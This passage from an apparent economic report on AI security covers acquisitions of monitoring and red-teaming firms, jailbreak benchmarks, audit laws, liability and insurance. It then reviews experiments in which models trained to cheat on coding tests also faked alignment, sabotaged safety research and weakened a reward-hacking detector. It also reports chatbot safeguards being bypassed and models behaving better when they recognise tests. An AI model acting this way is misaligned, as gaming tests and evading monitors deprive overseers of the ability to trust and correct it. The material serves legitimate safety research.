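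Monitoring products record what agents do and raise alarms. Acuvity's product covers AI use in web browsers, on employees' computers and in the servers that connect agents to tools, according to Help Net Security's *Proofpoint acquires Acuvity to secure AI and agent-driven workflows* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike sells a "kill switch" that lets an administrator stop an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access.

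Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Software can now do much of this. A product from the start-up Dreadnode tries more than 100 known attack strategies on a customer's AI system and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. Mindgard (2026), which sells a similar service, announced in November that it could pass its findings directly to customers' defensive agents as code fixes or new filter rules. A system that passes such a test may still be vulnerable to attacks that the test did not include.

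Developers also offer bug bounties, which are rewards for finding and reporting flaws. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions. Bounties are good value for developers because they pay only for successful attacks. If nobody claims a bounty, the system may be secure, or the reward may be too small to attract skilled people.

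### Who has paid, and how much

The seven priced deals include only three for which the buyer published a figure:

| Announced | Buyer | Start-up | Price | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650–700 million | Press estimate |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $180 million | Buyer's regulatory filing |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Buyer's announcement |
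| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $190 million | Buyer's results |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | About $260 million | Press report |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | About $400 million | Press report |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | About $95 million | Press report |

Press figures for these deals can be far too high, so unconfirmed prices deserve some scepticism. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) relayed an estimate of $250 million to $300 million. A month later, Investing.com's *SentinelOne announces acquisitions of Prompt Security and Observo with equity issuance* (2025) gave the figure from the company's filing, about $180 million. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* also gave a higher figure than Check Point (2026), which reported paying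 about $190 million in net cash. Those two figures are not strictly comparable, because net cash excludes any cash Lakera already held and perhaps other forms of payment.

Palo Alto Networks gave no price for Protect AI. SecurityWeek took its estimate from the Israeli news site Globes, which was also the source of the high estimate for Prompt Security. CrowdStrike's three purchases also have only press figures. CrowdStrike (2025) announced in September 2025 that it would buy Pangea, which specialises in preventing prompt injection. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike snaps up Pangea to boost AI security* gives the price as $260 million. The prices of Fiddler and Dreadnode come from The Wall Street Journal, according to Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M*.

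Fiddler's product evaluates agents before a firm deploys them, traces their decisions and keeps records for audits. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, attributes the purchases to the risk that agents will behave in ways conventional security tools cannot catch. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, advertises Fiddler as a way to show a regulator or a board what an agent did, so some customers will buy it for compliance.

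Acquisition prices do not prove that the acquired companies had large sales. F5 expected buying CalypsoAI to have no material effect on its revenue or operating results, so it was paying for technology, staff and a chance of future sales. These large security companies' accounts rarely show whether such sales followed. Check Point, for example, reported $1.22 billion in revenue from all its security subscriptions in 2025, with no separate figure for AI in its summary.

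Investors are making the same bet on future sales. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026, partly to protect coding agents while they run (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). AIR Security announced its $50 million on the same day, and Rein Security's $25 million round was reported five weeks later (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*). Recent acquisitions explain the enthusiasm. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) puts Fiddler's total funding at $100 million, so if the reported price is right, CrowdStrike is paying four times what investors had put in.

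Totals for "AI security" can mislead because the label is so broad. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) applies it to Applied Compute, which Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy in November 2026 for $4.5 billion. Applied Compute's platform is for training and running open-weight models, which anyone can download. That deal is largely for the means of building AI products, and it costs more than twice as much as the seven start-ups in the table. Sellers' forecasts are even weaker evidence. CrowdStrike's planned purchase of Zscaler, another security firm, is supposed to expand its "total addressable market" by more than $185 billion, but that figure is only an estimate of what customers might buy.

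### When the developer buys the defence

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI systems for weaknesses such as prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leaks. OpenAI is building the tests into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run agents. It evidently expects security testing to help it sell agents.

OpenAI did not publish the price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million and investors reportedly valued it at $86 million in July 2025. The company had a little over 20 employees, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026). OpenAI claims that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools. The basic tools are free, so this shows that large companies want to test their AI systems,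 but not how many pay.

Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to buy Opaque Systems, whose technology uses hardware protections to keep sensitive data secure while AI processes it. Opaque's staff will help improve the security of Anthropic's models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's October roundup. The technology should appeal to customers with confidential data, so Anthropic may recover the cost through sales. Neither company's purchase is good evidence that a developer will pay for jailbreak defences without outside pressure, because customers want the acquired products for their own protection.

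Software companies outside the security industry are buying AI security firms too. Vanta, which helps companies show that they meet security standards, agreed in November to buy Pillar Security. Anaconda, whose staff compiled one of the agent accident registries described earlier, bought Enkrypt AI in August, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports.

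### Whether the defences work

The best available comparison of jailbreak defences is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four leading models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak attempt, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, which implies roughly $140 or less for the weakest model.

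This gap also suggests that few customers choose a model for its resistance to jailbreaks. If many did, we would expect Google and xAI, which make the two weaker models, to have closed the gap, since both have plenty of money and skilled staff. The gap more likely reflects what each developer decided to do about a risk that falls on other people.

A test by the Italian research institute AI4I (2026) produced worse results for the strongest models. Its most effective automated attack got Claude Opus 4.8 to give harmful answers to 11.5% of harmful requests, and Fable 5 to do so for 6.1%. Across all the attacks, a panel confirmed 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. AI4I concluded that even the best models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

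In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting attack plans largely viable, although its investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. The official account is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

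GAO ran too few trials to compare the four products and gave them different scenarios. It also did not measure whether the chatbots were more useful than an ordinary web search, which was Anthropic's main objection, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reported that the model generally refused more often, but GAO did not verify this.

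FAR.AI's results seem to conflict with the other two because the tests used different standards. FAR.AI looked for a method that would work reliably on dangerous requests, AI4I counted each harmful answer, and GAO needed only enough useful information for one plan. A model can be hard to break completely and still give a persistent user harmful information.

Defences against prompt injection have also done badly against determined testers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences were research methods, so commercial products may do better, but a seller that tests only with old attacks could also overestimate its product.

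### Why firms may buy the wrong protection

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what can happen when sellers know the quality of a used car and buyers do not. Buyers will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so average quality falls, and buyers then offer even less.

The same could happen with protection against prompt injection. In this invented example, attacks cost a firm $100,000 a year. A good filter prevents 80% of the losses and costs its seller $50,000 a year to provide. A weak filter prevents 10% and costs $5,000. A firm that could tell them apart would pay up to $80,000 a year for the good filter, and both sides would gain.

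Now suppose that half the filters on sale are good and the firm cannot tell which. On average, a filter is worth $45,000 to the firm, less than a good one costs to provide, so sellers of good filters leave the market. The firm buys a weak filter for between $5,000 and $10,000 and still loses $90,000 a year to attacks.

Firms have trouble judging these products even after they buy them. A year without a known attack may mean that the filter worked, that nobody attacked, or that an agent leaked data unnoticed while finishing its assigned task. A product that stopped last year's attacks may also fail against new ones. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) warns that safeguards need continuous development, so a buyer has to judge both the current product and how well the seller will keep developing it.

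A weak filter can waste money and also lead to more successful attacks. If it halves the success rate of attacks, but the firm feels safe enough to let its agents read three times as much outside material, successful attacks rise by 50%.

The market has not collapsed the way the example suggests, partly because buyers can learn about quality. A large firm can hire its own testers. A security company about to spend $180 million on a start-up can examine the product much more closely than an ordinary customer, and afterwards it can compare results across thousands of customers. It then has its own reputation to protect. But a trusted brand can also make a weak product easier to sell, especially as part of a large package.

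Independent tests would help more. FAR.AI's figures are useful because any buyer can understand the cost of an attack, but they rank the safeguards of AI models, and a firm buying an injection filter needs comparable figures for filters. The tester must also have no stake in the result. Promptfoo could once test OpenAI's models as an outsider, but OpenAI is now buying it. OpenAI has promised to keep the existing tools open source, so outsiders can at least check how the tests work.

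### What carries over to alignment research

Some of this work should also help against a model whose own aims are wrong. A fixed limit on permissions works whatever the reason for the bad behaviour. If the invoice agent cannot send files outside the firm, it cannot leak the customer list, whether for an attacker or for its own purposes. Monitoring and kill switches also work in both cases, provided the monitor checks for harmful actions and not just for signs of a hacker.

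Red-teaming methods from security partly carry over to alignment research. Security testers and alignment researchers both search for behaviour that a developer hoped was absent, and both learn to distrust a defence that has been tested only against old attacks. However, a model that recognises tests can behave well in either group's tests.

Filters that look for an attacker's instructions help least. If the invoice agent leaks data because of an aim it acquired in training, the invoices contain nothing suspicious for the filter to find. CaMeL has a similar gap. It keeps outsiders from changing the agent's plan, but the design assumes that the model writing the plan is trying to do what the user asked. A model with other aims could include a harmful step from the start.

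A model can also have more information about the defences than most outside attackers. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, which may come to include the software that monitors Claude. Security customers have little reason to pay for research on defending against the model itself while the attackers they worry about are people.

The market also trains people who could later work on alignment, though it competes for them too. Dreadnode's staff will join a CrowdStrike research laboratory after the sale, and Promptfoo's will work on OpenAI's platform for business customers. Both groups have skills that alignment teams need, but they will spend their time on problems that customers already pay to solve.

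## Legal records: statutes, liability and insurance as sources of demand

Security customers pay to protect themselves, mostly from other people. The law can also make a company pay to protect strangers, by requiring it to test or audit its models, fining it, or letting people it harms claim damages. An insurer that may have to cover those damages can add its own safety conditions.

An order needs a penalty to be effective. A company that cares only about money will obey if obeying costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $10 million fine with a 20% chance of enforcement therefore gives such a company a reason to spend up to $2 million on compliance.

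### Who must buy what, and by when

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must do | Start | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No, but regulators can send in experts |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suppliers and users of AI for purposes such as hiring | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only for some systems |
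| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents, pay fees | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors and verification bodies | Meet state standards | Signed in autumn 2026 | Nobody has to hire one |
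| White House accord | Six companies | Set up internal controls and board oversight | Signed in September 2026 | Promised, but voluntary |

The largest fines are in the EU. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue is about $138 million for 2025 and already about $1 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which is enough to justify a good deal of testing. The Commission can also demand documents from developers, evaluate a model through independent experts, and order a developer to withdraw it.

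The duties for high-risk uses will create demand later than suppliers expected. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Many suppliers with the 2027 deadline may assess their own systems, so outside assessors will have less work than the list of duties suggests.

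New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither New York's law nor California's earlier law on frontier models requires an independent audit.

California has instead worked on the supply of auditors. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify that an AI system complies with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to the technology news site CIO Dive. The March 2026 draft of AB 1405 banned conflicts of interest and let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. A register makes auditors easier to trust but does not by itself create demand for their services.

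The White House accord might give external auditors six customers. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that each company promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it. The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Each signatory could therefore choose how strict an auditor to hire.

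The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In the race models, common rules help because no firm falls behind by following them. But Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Accounting firms have noticed the opportunity. Five weeks after the signing, EY published Duggan's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026) in the part of its website that promotes its assurance services. This suggests that EY expects customers, but it doesn't show that EY has found any.

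### What the Illinois audit covers

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement takes effect for each developer on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law.

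A developer is covered if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. It chooses and pays its own auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may remove trade secrets and security details.

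The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and victims gain no new right to damages. A developer that skipped its audit would also have to explain why to investors and customers, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

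The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework. The framework must cover ten topics, but the developer decides what to promise under each one, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than an ambitious one.

One of the ten topics, which matters a great deal for alignment, requires the developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Customers have no direct reason to pay for that. The developer must also report within 72 hours if a model deceives it to escape monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

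The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that looks hard for deception will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't look. The audit could partly correct this by exposing weak monitoring, but only if the developer promised better monitoring in its framework.

### What Congress may change

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in summer 2026, would require independent audits nationwide. As introduced, it would also have barred states from adding their own audit duties. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

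Trahan's new version would also require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI with little human work, and submit it to audits, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Developers would then have to pay for outside checks on capability automation itself, which no state law in the table specifically requires.

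Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the president still prefers self-policing. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate, speaking at a panel on 1 December, both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. For now, audit firms can plan on little demand outside Illinois.

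### Who pays for an agent's damage

A business that buys an agent usually bears most of the loss when the agent harms it. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If a firm pays $24,000 a year for an agent that destroys $500,000 worth of data (invented figures), it can recover less than 5% of its loss under such a cap. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap.

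A liability cap does not bind people who never signed the contract, but they still have to work out whom to sue. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, describes how the business using an agent may blame the developer's model, while the developer replies that the business set the agent up badly. The PocketOS case shows that both sides can be partly right.

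Courts have been reluctant to let a business blame its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The award was only a few hundred dollars, but the same reasoning would apply to larger losses.

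Suppliers can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the maker of the screening software, and raised the possibility that the company had acted as the employers' legal agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot company. Neither ruling found the company liable. None of the three cases settles who pays when an AI agent hacks a stranger's systems while doing an assigned task.

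Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking sue the operators and developers of the AI agents responsible, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Either law would give developers a reason to pay for restraining their agents even when customers did not ask for it.

Regulators have turned to consumer protection law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law nationally, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over their safety incidents (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)). The subpoenas seek marketing materials and documents on incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The day before the FTC's confirmation, eight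 state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it wants to compare the companies' claims with their conduct. If the two differ, a company can close the gap by making its agents safer or by claiming less. The inquiry should therefore create demand for lawyers and careful wording, and for safety work only where the company still wants to advertise safety.

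### What insurers exclude

Most ordinary business insurance policies were written before anyone sold AI agents, so many neither mention nor exclude AI losses. Insurers' exposure to agents is therefore largely unpriced, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI. Where premiums don't reflect this risk, insurers give customers no reason to reduce it.

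Insurers have begun to remove this accidental cover. AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and through errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). Some insurers have also added "absolute" AI exclusions to certain policies for directors and officers, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

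A launch post on Y Combinator's website for the start-up Klaimee claims that an organization whose forms are standard for 70% of the American market is making such exclusions the default. Klaimee sells AI insurance, so it benefits if the gap in coverage sounds wide. An exclusion still takes effect only when an insurer attaches it to a particular policy.

Victims may be better insured than the companies whose AI agents harm them. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) uses the Hugging Face intrusion as its example. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, so a victim could well have a valid claim. The operator's cyber policy may not cover harm to others, and its errors and omissions policy generally requires someone to show that the operator did something wrong.

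This arrangement compensates the victim, but unless the victim's insurer recovers its money from the operator, cyber insurance customers in general pay for the accident through their premiums, and the operator has little financial reason to prevent the next one.

### What insurers sell instead

New insurance policies for AI are filling part of the gap. From January 2027, Cowbell will insure small and medium-sized American businesses against AI agents that exceed their authority, act without required approval or expose data. Its policy can also cover misdirected payments and runaway AI usage charges. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would pay for its own mistakes, so it has a stronger reason to make its monitoring work than a company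 that only sells software.

Insurance coverage limits are low for the largest AI developers. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

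Data on premiums are hard to find. The website AgentInsured estimates that $5 million in cover costs $15,000 to $45,000 a year, but it gives no source and calls this an emerging observation. If the estimate is roughly right, lower premiums alone will not fund much safety work, because even a 50% discount for good safety would save a firm at most $22,500 a year, enough to pay for a few weeks of an engineer's time.

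Insurers set premiums cautiously or refuse cover partly because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a limit of $5 million and a 0.5% annual chance of a full claim. It expects to pay $25 million a year. If the claims are independent, a year with more than 15 claims will occur less than once in 10,000 years. But if every customer uses the same model and a single fault triggers all the claims at once, the insurer has a 0.5% chance each year of owing $5 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive a bad year.

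### The standards insurers ask for

The best-known attempt to connect insurance with safety testing is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often require customers to take certain steps.

AIUC mainly sells to start-ups whose own customers are hesitating. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* gives the example of an AI customer-support agent stuck in a trial because the buyer's security team wants test results and its lawyers want to know who pays if something goes wrong. The start-up gets a certificate for the security team and an insurance policy with a limit of up to $50 million for the lawyers. The source is promotional, but the logic is sound, because a start-up that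 would not pay $50,000 to cut its premium might pay it to close a $1 million sale.

The standard's requirements reflect those buyers' fears. One clause requires companies to appoint independent testers at least every three months to check for hallucinated answers. More generally, insurers may base cover on permissions, human approval, monitoring and audit trails (PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?*). These controls resemble what the founder of PocketOS demanded after losing his database. They limit what an agent can do, whatever its aims, but don't reward a developer for improving those aims.

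AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors and prices the insurance, while a licensed insurer issues the policy and pays the claims, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. AIUC earns commission on each policy, so it gains from certifying more companies, and it does not directly pay when a certified agent fails. The insurer can withdraw if claims are too high, which should push AIUC over time to make the standard guard against common failures. That pressure will be much weaker for failures that have not happened yet, because they have produced no claims.

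### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability gives a company the right incentive only if its assets and insurance can cover the damages. A company that cannot cover them is called judgment-proof. Steven Shavell analysed the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), and advanced AI could be an extreme example.

Suppose a developer's system has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss is

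0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

If the developer is worth $1 trillion and has no significant insurance, a court cannot take more than that. Its expected liability is at most

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would halve the risk. It would prevent an expected $5 billion in losses but save the developer at most $0.5 billion in liability, so a developer that cares only about profit will not buy it.

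Even $0.5 billion may be too high. If the disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway, its owners already stand to lose the whole $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing. A lawsuit also requires surviving victims and a working court.

The problem disappears for smaller accidents. If the same developer had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, it could pay in full, and liability would give it a reason to spend up to $100 million to eliminate the risk. Liability is therefore a reasonable tool for preventing an agent from hacking a company, but a poor one for preventing loss of control over AI systems.

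### Two proposed remedies

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are harmful incidents that could have been far worse. Courts would charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked, while it still has money to pay.

In the example, ordinary liability leaves out $9 billion of the expected loss. Suppose the same fault also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $100 million. A court could make up the missing $9 billion by adding $90 billion in punitive damages for that accident, which the developer can afford, since 10% of $90 billion is $9 billion. If the $2 billion safeguard halves the chance of each accident, it now saves the developer about $5 billion in expected liability, so the developer buys it.

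But the court would have to know how likely the catastrophe was. If the true chance were 0.01%, the right addition would be $9 billion, a tenth as much, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. The award would also be 900 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the actual damage would be constitutional.

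A developer that would owe $90 billion for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it. And a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to do harm might cause no small accidents beforehand for a court to punish.

Weil's other main proposal is compulsory insurance. An insurer would have to approve a developer's safeguards before the developer could release a model, and could refuse or charge more if the safeguards were poor. The developer would therefore pay for risk every year instead of only after a disaster.

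The largest policies above would cover 0.0005% of a $10 trillion loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but even $10 billion would cover only a thousandth of the loss. An insurer, too, is judgment-proof for losses beyond its own capital. Some industry officials have called for the US government to cover the rest. That would protect victims, but it would weaken developers' reason to be careful unless the government charged riskier developers more.

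### Does compliance buy safety or paperwork?

A developer under audit has a reason to spend money on things an auditor can easily check, such as a written policy, a log of its agents' actions and a list of completed tests. A researcher who spends a year looking for signs that a model has hidden aims may have nothing to show at the end, even if the work was worth doing. Compliance spending may therefore draw staff away from the problems that are hardest to measure.

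At the December panel, Matt Schruers, the head of a trade association, said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He represents companies that would have to pay for audits, but his concern is valid. If an audit relies only on tests, a developer can pass because its model recognises the tests and behaves better during them.

Some checkable safety measures are more than paperwork, though. METR and Redwood Research found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which is the kind of fault that outsiders can detect and a developer can fix. The gap matters as much for a misaligned agent as for a clumsy one. An audit that paid experts to search for such gaps would provide real protection.

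Other industries give some reason for optimism. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Boilers became much safer over the following decades, though better materials and state codes also helped. The evidence for government inspections is stronger. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces.

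Whether an audit works can depend on who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less in response.

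Illinois has adopted only part of this design. It bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer still picks its auditor and can pick another the next year. Utah legislators are considering how to prevent the same conflict of interest, according to Keith. A state could assign auditors from a register like California's and pay them from fees on developers. Illinois already plans to collect such fees to administer its law.

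The Gujarat researchers could catch a dishonest auditor by measuring the same chimney again. An AI regulator could similarly check an audit of access controls, logs and monitors by sending a second team to attack them. But neither the auditor nor the second team has a comparable way to detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

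## Controlled experiments: whether fixing what customers notice also fixes what they cannot see

Customers and auditors mostly act on failures that somebody can detect. This would matter less if fixing those failures also fixed the hidden ones. A firm that pays for an agent that doesn't cheat on software tests might then also get, without intending to, one that doesn't deceive its developer.

Sales figures can't show whether fixing the faults customers notice also fixes the ones they can't see, because that depends on how AI models learn. Researchers can test this more directly by giving a model a visible fault, trying repairs, and checking what else changes.

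### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

Reward hacking is a good fault to study because customers already dislike it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where cheating was possible.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It pretended to share its developer's aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of runs.

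Several repairs worked, but on different parts of the problem. When the model never learned to cheat, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Ordinary safety training, which uses chatbot-style conversations, made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training did better, as did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model kept cheating, but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared. One plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to break rules in general only when it cheats against its instructions.

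Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result outside Anthropic in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They trained Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and hinted at ways to cheat. They then scored the model on ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether it would frame a colleague to expand its own role.

| Training | Did the model cheat? | Wider misbehaviour (average score) |
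|---|---|---|
| Loopholes closed | No | Low |
| Loopholes open | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| Loopholes open, with permission to cheat | Yes | About as low as in models that never cheated |
| Loopholes open, after training on documents that defended cheating | Yes, and it learned sooner | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

The last row shows a repair that appeared to work but failed. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. They hoped this would have the same effect as permission to cheat. Afterwards the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but it then became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. A buyer who judged the repair by questioning the model would have bought one that made the problem worse.

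The most encouraging result for commercial demand is that closing loopholes in training also prevented the more serious hidden problem, because customers who complain about broken software give developers a reason to close them. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, reduces the hidden problem but leaves the customer with an agent that cheats. No customer would ask for it, but a developer may use it anyway because it takes so little effort.

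Chat-style safety training is more worrying because it removes the misbehaviour from the conversations where most people would notice it. A developer that responded only to complaints could stop at that point.

These experiments also provide clearer evidence about preventing cheating than about correcting it later. A model that never cheats does not develop the wider problem, but training a model to stop cheating may not remove everything that came with it. Preventing cheating completely is hard, too. Developers have had a commercial reason to stop it for years, yet the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking abilities.

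The size of the link depends on the model and the test. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of problems, and another AI model graded the results. They cite a replication by AISI researchers that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, the same as a version trained without them. But it did worse than that version on most tests of deception and of sabotaging oversight, which a developer that ran only the main test would have missed.

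### Training against covert behaviour

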